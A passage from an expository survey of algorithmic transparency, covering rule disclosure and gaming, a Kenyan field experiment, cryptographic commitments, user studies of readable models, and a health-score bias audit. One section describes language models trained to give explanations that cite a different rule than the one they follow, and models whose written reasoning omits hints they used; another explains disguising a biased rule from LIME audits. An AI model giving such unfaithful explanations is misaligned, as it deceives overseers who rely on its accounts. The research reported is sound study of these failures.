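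These losses arise because the lender plans as if applicants knew the rule. If it could predict their guesses, it could set a threshold that accounts for them. But a lender that hides its rule loses the easiest way to predict how applicants will respond.

### When publishing makes applicants improve

In the examples so far, people who raise their scores never become better borrowers. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) also considers changes that have a real benefit. In its model, a firm offers a job at a fixed wage and wants to hire only highly capable people, but cannot observe ability. It can observe one feature that makes people more productive, such as training, which capable applicants can acquire more easily. It can also observe a feature that is merely more common among capable applicants, such as the web browser they used to apply. Anyone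 can switch browsers with almost no effort, so the firm seems to have a very strong reason to keep its rule secret.

If the firm hides its rule, applicants know that training counts but don't know that their choice of browser does too. Capable applicants already stand out by their browser and have little reason to train. If the firm publishes the rule, everyone switches to the browser it favors, and capable applicants can stand out only by training. Suppose the job is worth 10, and a week of training costs a capable applicant 1 and a less capable one 2. The less capable will train for up to five weeks, so the capable must train slightly longer to stand out. The firm can still tell the two groups apart, and its recruits now have just over five weeks of training that they paid for themselves.

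If training is only slightly easier for capable applicants than for others, both groups train and the firm hires both. The firm still gains from publishing its rule if training raises productivity enough. It may have more reason to publish when the browser predicts ability well, because capable applicants train least then.

Wang and colleagues find that in most cases where the firm prefers to publish its rule, applicants would prefer secrecy, and vice versa. Both sides can gain from publication when training is moderately expensive and costs the two groups similar amounts. For a lender, a line on the card that rewards a year of punctual payments might work like training. A line that rewards good clothes would work like the browser, and publishing it would soon make it useless.

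### Showing applicants the draw

A designer can also choose its rule partly at random. In *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024) study a designer who judges applicants one at a time and revises the rule between them. Each applicant can switch to a limited number of other profiles, and an adversary picks applicants to cause as many mistakes as possible. If the designer's choices are predictable, the adversary can force nearly as many mistakes as there are profiles an applicant can switch to, even when one of the candidate rules is perfect. Drawing the rule at random makes it harder for the adversary to plan. The designer must then decide whether applicants should see which rule was drawn or only the probability of each.

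Suppose the lender draws one of ten documents at random and approves anyone who submits it. A qualified applicant could obtain any of the ten but has time for only one. She has a 10% chance of approval if she knows only the odds, but she can bring the right document if she sees the draw first. An unqualified applicant who could obtain any one of them would get through too, but he would also do so if the lender always required the same document and published that rule.

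Ahmadi and colleagues prove that showing applicants the draw is also better for the designer. If applicants see only the odds, the designer's mistakes beyond those of the best fixed rule can grow in proportion to the number of applicants. If they see the draw, these extra mistakes grow at most with the two-thirds power of that number, so a thousand times as many applicants multiply them by at most about a hundred. An applicant who has seen the draw responds to one rule, so the designer learns how that rule would perform if used alone.

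### Why the models disagree

The four models make different assumptions about what people do when they lack information, and about whether their efforts have any value.

| Model | What people do without full information | Can a change make them more deserving? | Effect of disclosure on the designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akyol and colleagues | Report honestly | No | Never helps |
| Ghalme and colleagues | Guess the rule and respond to the guess | No | Helps if wrong guesses affect enough people |
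| Wang and colleagues | Overlook the feature that is easy to fake | Yes | Helps if it leads to enough useful effort |
| Ahmadi and colleagues | Respond to the odds | No | Helps the designer learn |

A tax office that doesn't disclose why it selects returns may come close to the first model, since few taxpayers learn why the office picked them. Credit scoring is closer to the second, because millions of people receive scores and compare them. All four models assume that people calculate their best response correctly, but real applicants may be lazier or more confused.

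### A field experiment in Kenya

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) tested how people respond to decision rules in an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. About 27% of Kenyan adults then had an outstanding loan from a digital lender, and such lenders score people by how they use their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid people according to how a rule classified them.

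In the first stage, participants used their phones as usual, and the researchers compared this behaviour with their answers to a survey. Next, to measure how easily people could change their behaviour, the researchers used the app to offer small payments for changing one behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text sent that week. Participants changed their texts more readily than their calls, and outgoing messages and calls more readily than incoming ones. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th. Björkegren and colleagues point out that if everyone had the same ability, gaming would shift all scores equally and leave the predictions intact.

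In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) to people it classified as high earners, intelligent or very active phone users. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a standard rule or a manipulation-resistant one, and either hid the rule or disclosed it. When they disclosed it, they showed every weight and provided a calculator for trying out changes. Each rule used only three behaviours so that people could follow it.

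The standard rule for income added 0.625 US cents for every outgoing call, subtracted 0.395 for every text sent and added 0.065 for every text received. The resistant rule took people's likely response into account. In its model, people change a behaviour by the behaviour's weight divided by a measure of how hard the behaviour is to change. This measure was 0.035 for texts sent, so the standard weight should lead people to send about 11 fewer texts a week (0.395 ÷ 0.035). The resistant rule cut the weight to 0.107, which should reduce the change to about three texts. For calls, the measure was 0.591, so even the standard weight should produce only about one extra call. The resistant rule lowered that weight only slightly, to 0.542.

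Participants who saw the rule for income made 12 more calls a week than they did without an incentive and sent 16 fewer texts. Those who knew only that the app was looking for high earners moved in the wrong direction, with 7 fewer calls and 14 more texts. These averages are very uncertain, with standard errors of 9 to 10 calls and 15 to 16 texts, so none of them differs clearly from zero. The prediction errors give a better idea of the effect. The table shows the typical gap, averaged over the three traits, between what a rule paid people and what their true traits should have earned them:

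| Rule | Hidden | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Manipulation-resistant | $3.80 | $4.31 |

Disclosure increased the standard rule's error by 23%. Björkegren and colleagues attribute only an 8% increase in error to transparency, because they compare the disclosed resistant rule with the hidden standard rule. But the resistant rule did slightly better than the standard rule when both were hidden, and disclosure increased its error by 13%. The 8% figure is right for an organisation that would otherwise use an ordinary secret rule, and the 13% figure for one that would otherwise use the best secret rule it could find.

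Both figures are rough, because each of the four averages rests on about 200 to 250 weekly results. The rules also predicted two of the traits poorly, as three behaviours explained less than 2% of the variation in income and less than 1% in measured intelligence. And people may try much harder to get a loan than to win a few dollars. According to research that Björkegren and colleagues cite, local officials in Colombia learned the formula that determined who could join a welfare programme, and the resulting manipulation was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

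In the experiment, people also found it harder to manipulate complicated measures, such as the variation in the length of their calls, than simple ones, such as the average length. A designer who limits a rule to facts that applicants can easily understand may therefore be choosing the facts that applicants can most easily change.

The usual alternative is to keep the rule secret and retrain it when people start gaming it. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this in an example chosen to show the danger. Gaming raised the standard rule's average squared error from 0.27 to almost 4,000. Retraining on all past data took about a thousand rounds to approach the accuracy of the resistant rule, and retraining on only the latest round never stabilised. A lender can instead plan for gaming before disclosing anything. The researchers asked 177 people, including academics and staff of the centre that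 ran the study, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the incentives. The costs of gaming implied by their answers were too low, but had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs.

### Secrecy that protects the designer

All these studies assume that the designer wants accurate decisions. Cofone and Strandburg doubt this, because much of the harm from mistakes falls on applicants and the public. A designer may accept a crude proxy to save money, or may work hardest to avoid the mistakes it would be blamed for. Cofone and Strandburg cite PredPol, a crime-prediction program whose warnings were false alarms 99.4% to 99.9% of the time. Police departments would complain to the vendor about missed crimes, but the people wrongly flagged had no say. A designer in this position has reason to exaggerate the danger of gaming.

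Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosing a fact about a rule leads to harmful gaming only when four conditions hold. The rule must rely on a proxy loose enough to game. The fact must concern something people can change, and they must find the change worthwhile. The change must also not make them more deserving of a favorable decision. Applicants cannot change their age, for example, so a lender can safely disclose how much age counts.

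To judge whether a designer's worry about gaming is sincere, they would look at how often the rule approves people who don't deserve it and refuses people who do. They expect accurate rules to be hard to game. For example, a charity that wants committed staff could require five years of volunteering for ten hours a week, which few uncommitted people would fake. Requiring only ten hours in total would be easy to fake, but it would be a poor sign of commitment even if nobody faked it. Some accurate rules can still be gamed. Visiting a gang's hideout may be an excellent sign of membership until the gang learns that the police are watching and moves elsewhere.

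There is little reason to keep a very inaccurate rule secret either, since it has little accuracy to protect. Gaming is therefore a serious objection to disclosure mainly for moderately accurate rules, and for these the pattern of errors matters. If a rule already approves many undeserving people, its owner evidently tolerates that kind of error and should have trouble explaining why more of it, caused by gaming, would be so harmful. If the rule refuses many deserving people, they could use disclosure to correct its mistakes. Unequal accuracy between groups is another warning sign. A rule that is right 90% of the time can be right for 97% of a group that makes up 78% of applicants, and for only 65% of everyone else. In such cases, Cofone and Strandburg would require the designer to justify the pattern or disclose more.

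The threshold example is a problem for the first step of this test. The lender's card made no errors before publication, yet unqualified applicants could beat it at a cost of 2. Past error rates show how well a proxy works when people don't try to change it, but not how easily they could. Cofone and Strandburg would let the lender argue that its card is one of the exceptions. Cost estimates like those from Kenya would be better evidence for that argument than the error rates.

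Different error rates also don't prove that a designer has been careless or biased. Suppose the lender approves people with an 80% chance of repaying and refuses those with a 40% chance, and that these estimates are correct for everyone. In one group, 80 of 100 applicants have the higher chance, and in another, only 50 of 100 do. The lender will refuse 8 of the 72 people in the first group who would have repaid, or 11%, and 20 of the 60 in the second, or 33%, even though it used the same accurate estimates for both. This is a good reason to treat different error rates as grounds for asking questions rather than as proof of fault, as Cofone and Strandburg do.

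The lender may also find the figures hard to produce, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Cofone and Strandburg suggest reviewing a sample of cases more thoroughly, or at least publishing approval rates by group. They think an organisation that cannot estimate its errors at all should not use the rule for important decisions.

### Different information for different people

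An organisation can tell different audiences different things. Cofone and Strandburg distinguish the people a rule judges, the general public and commercial competitors. Telling the public a rule's objective, the sources of its training data and its error rates does not make gaming easier, because applicants cannot control any of these. If publishing the weights would invite gaming, the organisation can show them to an independent auditor or a government agency, or to a court under an order that limits who else may see them. Courts often protect trade secrets this way. Disclosure can also happen in stages, with more detail required if the first results look suspicious. Under such a scheme, X might have shown its feed's weights to an auditor without showing them to users.

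A rule can therefore be readable without being public. An auditor could check all sixteen combinations on the lender's original card and see how strict it is, while applicants saw only the reasons for their own refusals. The lender would get much of the benefit of an inspectable design with less gaming, though applicants would still try to guess the rule.

The auditor may have its own interests, especially if the lender pays its fees. It also needs to understand both lending and statistics. Cofone and Strandburg prefer full public disclosure where it is feasible, but they concede that a secret, gameable rule is sometimes the best society can get, because a better one would cost too much.

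### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

Even if the lender publishes its card, an auditor who reads it on Monday cannot be sure that the lender will use it for Anna on Tuesday. Before arguing that outsiders should check a system's purpose, Kroll worked on this problem with several colleagues. They wanted to achieve procedural regularity, which *accountable algorithms* (2016), a blog post about the project, defines as making all decisions under a rule announced in advance and applied consistently.

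*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) warns that people who read finished software can miss serious faults. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used internet security software, went unnoticed for two years although anyone could read the code. A four-line scorecard is much easier to check, but an outsider still needs evidence that the lender used it.

A cryptographic commitment can provide part of this evidence. Before accepting applications, the lender combines the card with a long random number and runs both through a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. It then publishes the string. Nobody can recover the card from the string, and the lender cannot find a different card that produces the same one. The random number prevents guessing. If each of four lines could be worth any whole number of points from −5 to 5 and the threshold could be any whole number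 from 0 to 10, there would be only 11⁵ = 161,051 possible cards. Without the random number, a competitor's computer could try them all in about a second.

When the lender refuses Anna, it also publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which is data that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement here is that the card in the envelope, applied to the facts in her application, gives a refusal. A second commitment can keep those facts private. Anyone can check the proof by computer, and every applicant's proof refers to the same envelope, so checking them all shows that the lender applied one card to everybody. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, a summary of a talk, describes public audit logs that are built from such proofs and preserve evidence for later investigations. If a court orders the lender to open the envelope, the lender cannot substitute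 a more defensible card.

The method can work even where the rules must stay secret permanently. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes it for government access to encrypted data. The public could verify, without seeing the rules or the data, that officials had followed the rules for access, and officials could not backdate a record.

But applying one rule to everyone does not make it a good rule. The card could contain a line that refuses anyone with Anna's date of birth and postcode, and the lender could still truthfully prove that all applicants were judged by the same card. To rule this out, the lender would also have to prove, for example, that the card uses neither fact, or let an auditor read it. The proof also does not check whether the facts in the application are correct, so it would not reveal that Anna's missed payment was the bank's own mistake.

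A commitment also leaves applicants to guess the threshold. The qualified applicants who stopped at 10.8 would have received valid proofs that they had missed it. The method is therefore better suited to a tax office that doesn't want taxpayers to plan around its rule for choosing audits than to a lender whose good applicants need to know what it expects of them.

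## Experiments on people who read rules or explanations

Showing a rule to applicants or an auditor achieves little if they cannot spot its faults. Hoare expected the faults of a simple design to be obvious, and Rudin expects a loan officer to adjust a readable score that contains a mistake. Researchers have tested such expectations by giving people models with known faults.

### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

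Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose afterwards which comparisons to treat as their main tests. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. In its simpler version, the model was

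predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

An apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet therefore comes out at $840,000.

The researchers randomly divided the 1,250 participants in the first experiment into five groups. Two groups used the two-input model, and two used a model with eight inputs, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. In each pair, one group saw the weights and the other saw only the predictions. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about every apartment, and the two models gave the same prediction, to the nearest $100,000, for nearly all the apartments. Almost the only difference among the four groups with a model was therefore how the researchers presented it. After ten practice apartments, participants judged twelve new ones. They guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and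 then gave their own estimate of the price.

As the researchers had expected, people who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-input model. Following the predictions more closely would have helped them, because on ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the average participant in any group.

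The last two apartments were used to test whether people would catch a large mistake by the model. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula gives 3 × $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, which is far too high, because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom however few bedrooms there are. People who could see that weight corrected the price less than people who could not. The results were less consistent for the other apartment, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, and the two-input model predicted $1,190,000. People with no model gave the best estimates.

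Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then varied the experiment to find out why visible weights had made people worse at this:

| Experiment | People | Change | Effect of visible weights on correcting the three-bathroom price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Less correction |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, closer to the US average | Less correction |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants estimated every price before they heard of the model | No clear difference |
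| 4, without a warning | 397 | No guessing of the model's prediction | Less correction |
| 4, with a warning | 403 | A message said that the apartment had an unusual mix of rooms | No clear difference |

The researchers think the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. Participants who had already made their own estimate, or had read a warning, were more likely to have noticed the odd layout. People who could predict the model well may also have become attached to their own high guess, but this cannot fully explain the effect, which persisted in the fourth experiment, where there was no guessing. Results from the group that saw all eight weights also suggest overload. In the first two experiments, this group did worst at predicting the model, following it and estimating ordinary prices, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. *A Comprehensive Perspective on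 Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a similar result from a study of 100 people, in which larger explanations made readers slower and less satisfied.

The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Someone who first estimates $900,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and settles on $1,000,000 has given the prediction a weight of one third. The researchers found no significant difference in this weight between the simplest visible model and the eight-input hidden one. Attributing the hidden model's predictions to a human expert instead of a model made no significant difference either.

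Participants received a flat fee of $1.00 to $2.50 regardless of their accuracy, so they had little reason to study the weights. They priced one apartment at a time, and nobody had asked them to look for faults in the formula. The researchers invented the three-bathroom apartment after reading the weights and realising that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They say that detailed debugging would have been harder with an opaque model. The visible weights therefore helped the researchers check the model, even though they hindered the participants using it.

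### Familiar subjects and unfamiliar diagrams

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, recruited people who knew the subject matter, 168 who worked in schools and 168 who worked in property. The school workers judged models that predict which Portuguese pupils will fail their final year, and the property workers judged models that predict whether a house in King County, Washington, is worth at least $645,000. Each participant saw one readable model, either a decision tree or a linear formula, and one opaque random forest. Some forests came with a diagram from SHAP, a popular post-hoc method that divides a prediction among the inputs. For each model, participants predicted its output for one case and named its most important input.

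Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between readable and opaque models on either task, and participants rated the readable models as more confusing. The tree was the hardest to interpret. In the housing study, 76 people read a tree and chose the input they thought was most important. Thirty chose one input, 24 another, 20 a third and two a fourth, so at most 30 people can have been right. Of the 84 people who read the linear formula, 71 chose the same input. Bell and colleagues noticed that people who read a tree often chose the input at the top, or one at the bottom, as if its position showed its importance.

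This is weaker evidence against readable models than it first appears. Before answering, every participant saw an overview that included the importance of each input, even if the model was opaque. Participants could therefore find the most important input in the overview, and a tree diagram beside it could only confuse them. Some also thought the question was about the single case in front of them. Most importantly, participants never had to decide whether a model was wrong.

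Readers also need to know what the inputs mean. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, give the example of a loan refused because the applicant's "character" was too low. They asked people to rate their understanding of each input in two datasets. From the ten inputs that predicted best, they kept the five that people understood best, and the resulting models remained accurate. They have not yet tested whether readers do better with such models.

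### Bicycle rentals

In two later experiments, researchers in Dresden and Regensburg asked people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time. They studied related questions about additive models but did not directly repeat the apartment study.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, gave 280 people access to a model that predicted numbers of bicycles, with an average error of about 80. Half of the groups saw the model's six curves before they started. Among participants who had to decide in advance whether to rely on the model, 63.9% of those who had seen the curves chose it, compared with 60.2% of those who had not, a difference that could easily be chance. Letting participants adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles had a larger effect, with 73.9% choosing the model, compared with 51.1% when they had to accept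 its predictions unchanged.

The average error was 108.8 bicycles for people who saw the curves and 115.9 for the rest. People who saw the curves had lower error in all three versions of the task, but the difference was not statistically significant either. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 people to detect such a small effect reliably. Their result therefore does not rule out a small benefit from reading the curves, especially since participants saw them only once and may not have studied them.

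Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, came closer to testing whether people can find faults. In their pilot, 42 people predicted bicycle rentals with the help of an EBM that the researchers had deliberately trained on too little data. Among other oddities, the model predicted more rentals in high winds. Participants knew the model was imperfect, and they could earn up to £8 for accuracy. They practised with feedback on sixteen cases, half of which were chosen because the model did badly on them. On new cases, their average error was 99 bicycles, compared with 121 for the model.

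Participants were less successful at saying where the model went wrong. They correctly picked the range of an input where it made large errors about 33% of the time, compared with the 17% expected from guessing among the six answers. If they guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew about one answer in five. They may have improved on the model by using the feedback, or common sense about cycling in the wind, without learning much from the curves. The pilot can't show whether the curves helped, because everyone saw them. A chatbot that answered questions about the model helped no more than a written guide. Kruschel and colleagues plan a larger study that varies the curves, the feedback and the assistance separately.

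People's ratings of their own understanding are a poor substitute for testing it. In *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), people who saw how a forecasting model worked made fewer adjustments to its forecasts, but the group that received no explanation reported the highest understanding. This is a reason not to rely heavily on the ratings from the 36-person survey of simplified formulas.

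### What experts found in two real models

The best-known fault found by reading a model concerns pneumonia. In the 1990s, a US research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One method produced readable rules, including one that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, although doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

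The rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia was true of the records because hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. In an invented example, 10% of patients without asthma die, 20% of asthmatics would die with the same care, and intensive care reduces the asthmatics' rate to 5%. A model trained on these results learns that asthma halves the risk. If a hospital then uses the model to decide whom to send home, asthmatics lose the treatment that lowered their death rate.

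A test on held-out records would not have revealed the problem. The asthmatics in those records had received the same special care, so the model would have scored well by predicting that they would survive. To see the danger, someone had to know both that asthma is harmful and that the hospitals had treated these patients differently.

The project's neural network was much more accurate than logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77, but the researchers judged it too risky to use on patients. It had presumably learned the asthma pattern too. They could have corrected for that, but they had no way of knowing what similar patterns it contained. In a 2015 paper, Rich Caruana, who had trained the network, and several colleagues fitted an additive model to pneumonia records. Asthma again appeared to be protective, but this time a doctor could see the asthma term and change it without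 retraining the rest of the model.

Rudin's example comes from New York's electricity grid, where her team began working in 2007 to predict manhole fires and explosions. The data included repair tickets typed by dispatchers and cable records dating back to the nineteenth century. Rudin recalls that complex methods did no better than logistic regression. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), a fuller version of her workshop paper, she puts the difference between methods at no more than 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from showing the models to power engineers, whose comments helped the team correct the data, discover false assumptions about how it had arisen, and refine the question. This process produced the team's most accurate models, which were short and used meaningful inputs.

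Rudin concludes that readability can increase accuracy. Benchmarks such as TabArena cannot measure this benefit because they fix the dataset before comparing models. The engineers' corrections might also have improved an opaque model retrained on the repaired data. Even then, a readable model would have been useful for cleaning the data, whichever model the company finally used.

Reports like these can describe what happens when readers have expert knowledge, plenty of time and the power to change a model. Nobody planted the asthma rule or gave the doctors a list of possible answers. The New York engineers could say what was wrong with the records and the team could then fix them, neither of which is possible in a twenty-minute online task with a fixed model.

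But case reports can't show how often readers miss faults, because unnoticed faults go unreported. They also lack a comparison. Doctors could have found the asthma pattern in the neural network by changing only the asthma entry in a patient's record and comparing the two predictions. They would have had to suspect asthma first, whereas a reader of the rules could come across the pattern by accident. In an experiment, researchers know where the fault is, so they can count how often readers miss it. Random assignment also lets them separate the effect of reading a model from the reader's skill, which is how Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that visible weights could do harm. However, none of these experiments compared how well experts find the same hidden fault in a readable model and an opaque one.

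### When an explanation replaces the rule

A lender could keep its 400-tree ensemble and give the auditor a post-hoc explanation instead of a readable rule. Rudin's main objection is that such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the ensemble could replace it. The reader usually does not know which cases, so Anna cannot tell whether hers is one of them.

The argument is sound for an explanation that claims to describe the whole model, but it applies less directly to a narrow statement about one case. "You would have been approved without the missed payment" can be exactly true of the ensemble, and the lender can check it by rerunning the application without the missed payment. Such a statement still leaves out nearly everything else about the rule, which Rudin also criticizes. Her example is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most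 affected a neural network's answer. In one case, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially the same, so a reader could see which parts of the image mattered but not why the network gave one label rather than the other.

An unfaithful explanation can also wrongly suggest that a model is biased. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and found that race still predicted them after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin says this was evidence about ProPublica's model, not COMPAS, which seems to be nonlinear. If COMPAS scores fall steeply through people's twenties and then level off, a straight line for age will fit them badly, and the model may attribute part of the error to race if racial groups differ in age. COMPAS may therefore not depend on race except through its correlation with other factors. Rudin would call such results "summaries of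 predictions" rather than explanations.

She adds that whoever troubleshoots an explained model must troubleshoot two models. The explanation software can also introduce its own faults. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) describes a programming trap in which reading the obvious entry in the output reverses every explanation, so facts that raised a prediction appear to have lowered it. People who use only readable models avoid this work. *Position* (2026) surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners, nine of whom used only such models and so had no separate explanation whose faithfulness they needed to verify.

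### Innocent explanations of biased rules

A dishonest designer can exploit differences between a model and its explanation. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed this in a 2020 paper, *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, which Bell and colleagues cite as a warning about post-hoc methods. LIME explains a decision by making many small changes to the application.

These changes often produce applications that no real person would submit, such as one from a 20-year-old who has held the same job for 25 years. A designer can train a second model to recognise them, then build a system that applies a biased rule to applications that look real and a harmless rule to those that look artificial. LIME mostly tests applications that look artificial, so its explanation describes the harmless rule.

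Slack and colleagues tried this on real records of defendants, crime and credit, using rules that based every decision on a sensitive fact such as race or gender. Before the disguise, LIME correctly ranked that fact as the most important. Afterwards, it almost always ranked an irrelevant fact first. The disguise worked less well on SHAP, but SHAP still often gave a misleading answer.

The disguise works only if the auditor uses a method that tests the rule on artificial cases. An auditor who examined decisions about real applicants might still notice that the lender refused everyone from one group. With a scorecard, the auditor would only need to read the line that deducts points for membership in that group. A cryptographic commitment would expose a lender who handed over a false scorecard, but nothing comparable exposes a misleading explanation of a rule that the lender does use.

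Explanations can be wrong even when no one means to deceive. *Towards responsible AI for education* (2025) describes research in which SHAP and LIME often overstated the importance of less relevant inputs. In *Don't Be Fooled*, a study of 160 people, incorrect explanations of an AI system's correct advice made people and the system perform worse together, and people went on using the faulty reasoning they had picked up. A loan officer told for a year that postcodes explained the ensemble's correct refusals might likewise start refusing people by postcode.

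Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, can write explanations of their own answers, and these raise a similar problem. *Pando* (2026) trained models to follow one rule and give a reason that belonged to another. In its example, a model bases its decision on whether logging is on, but its explanation cites the user's access to tools. Models can also give incomplete explanations without such training. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted hints into questions. The models' written reasoning acknowledged the hint only 51.4% of the time. Explicitly telling the models to be open about hints raised this to 86.4%, but the share of correct answers fell from 43.6% to 27.7%.

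### What explanations can still do

An explanation that is sometimes wrong can still help an engineer. If it suggests that a model relies on something absurd, the engineer can test whether it does, and a false alarm wastes only time. "Why Should I Trust You?", the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, gives a well-known example. A classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies learned to recognise snow, because every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow. Of 27 graduate students who saw its predictions, 10 trusted it. After LIME highlighted the snow behind the animals, only 3 did.

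That is some evidence that explanations can help in debugging, though the researchers had planted a conspicuous fault and the explanation happened to be right. We can learn little from it about faults that an explanation misses. An auditor certifying that a model contains no unlawful rule has a harder task than an engineer looking for one more bug, because the auditor needs to know that the explanation leaves nothing out. Anyone who relies on an explanation to show that a decision met a legal standard needs to know this too.

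Explanations have done less to improve everyday decisions. Haag (2026) conducted a meta-analysis of experiments, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, and found that people did better with advice and explanations than with no support. But explanations added little to advice alone, and studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. The type of explanation made no significant difference. This fits the apartment and bicycle experiments, where people also gained more from having a model than from seeing inside it.

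The other defence of post-hoc explanation is that some tasks have no readable model that performs well. A hospital that uses a neural network to read scans cannot replace it with a scorecard, and an imperfect explanation may be better than none. Rudin accepts that neural networks have a large advantage with images, but argues that designers can still build some readability into them. She says that in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance she has never found a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box. Bell and colleagues are less worried about opaque models and compare them to a television, which people can operate without knowing how it makes the picture, though this comparison fits people who use a model better than those who have to fix it.

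*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* measures what an explanation method loses by turning its explanations back into a predictor and comparing that predictor with the original model. The opaque model had an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model and 0.895 for the predictor rebuilt from SHAP explanations. The paper concludes that an organisation could keep the opaque model's accuracy and give up little of what a readable model would have shown.

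The organisation would choose the opaque model because its AUC is 0.017 higher, but the predictor rebuilt from the explanations is no better than the additive model. The explanations therefore seem not to capture whatever makes the opaque model more accurate. If the opaque model refuses Anna and the additive model would accept her, she may be among the applicants whom the explanation serves worst.

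An overall figure can also hide differences between groups. For example, if an explanation matches a lender's model for 95% of 900 applicants in one group and 70% of 100 in another, the lender could truthfully report a 92.5% match overall, even though 30% of the smaller group received explanations that did not fit their decisions. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied the fairness of explanations and recommends telling users where they are less faithful.

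## Deployed systems and court cases

In experiments that test whether people can find faults in a decision rule, researchers usually choose the faults and allow a few minutes to find them. Outside experiments, organisations have applied flawed rules to hundreds of thousands of people, and auditors, journalists and judges have later worked out what went wrong. Some of these rules were opaque, but two of the most harmful were simple enough for anyone to check by hand.

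### A health score that predicted spending

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reports an audit, at a large academic hospital, of one of the most widely used products.

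The software turns a year of insurance claims into a risk score. It uses age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, but not race. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider everyone above the 55th. The researchers compared the scores with medical records and found that Black patients at the 97th percentile had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients with the same score.

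The fault lay in what the manufacturer had trained the software to predict, which was each patient's costs in the following year. It predicted these well. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so accurate cost predictions underestimated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including poorer access to care and less trust in doctors.

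The researchers then trained three new versions on the hospital's data, changing only what the software was to predict. The table describes the patients whom each version placed at or above the 97th percentile:

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
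| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those the programme would reach. Those patients accounted for 12.1% of spending instead of 16.5%, which matters to a health system that hopes to save money.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide. On one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the inputs and training process but changed the target to a combination of predicted health and predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The study's abstract reports a rise in the share of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, but this comes from a simulation in which the researchers swapped healthier White patients for sicker Black ones until the two groups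 were equally ill at the threshold. The simulation measures the size of the gap, and no retrained version of the software achieved that result.

Obermeyer and colleagues used the software's inputs, scores and objective, along with the patients' medical records, and did not need to follow its calculations. Outsiders can seldom get all of this information. A readable design would not have removed the bias. A short scorecard fitted to next year's spending would have had much the same bias, and neither race nor cost forecasts would have appeared on it.

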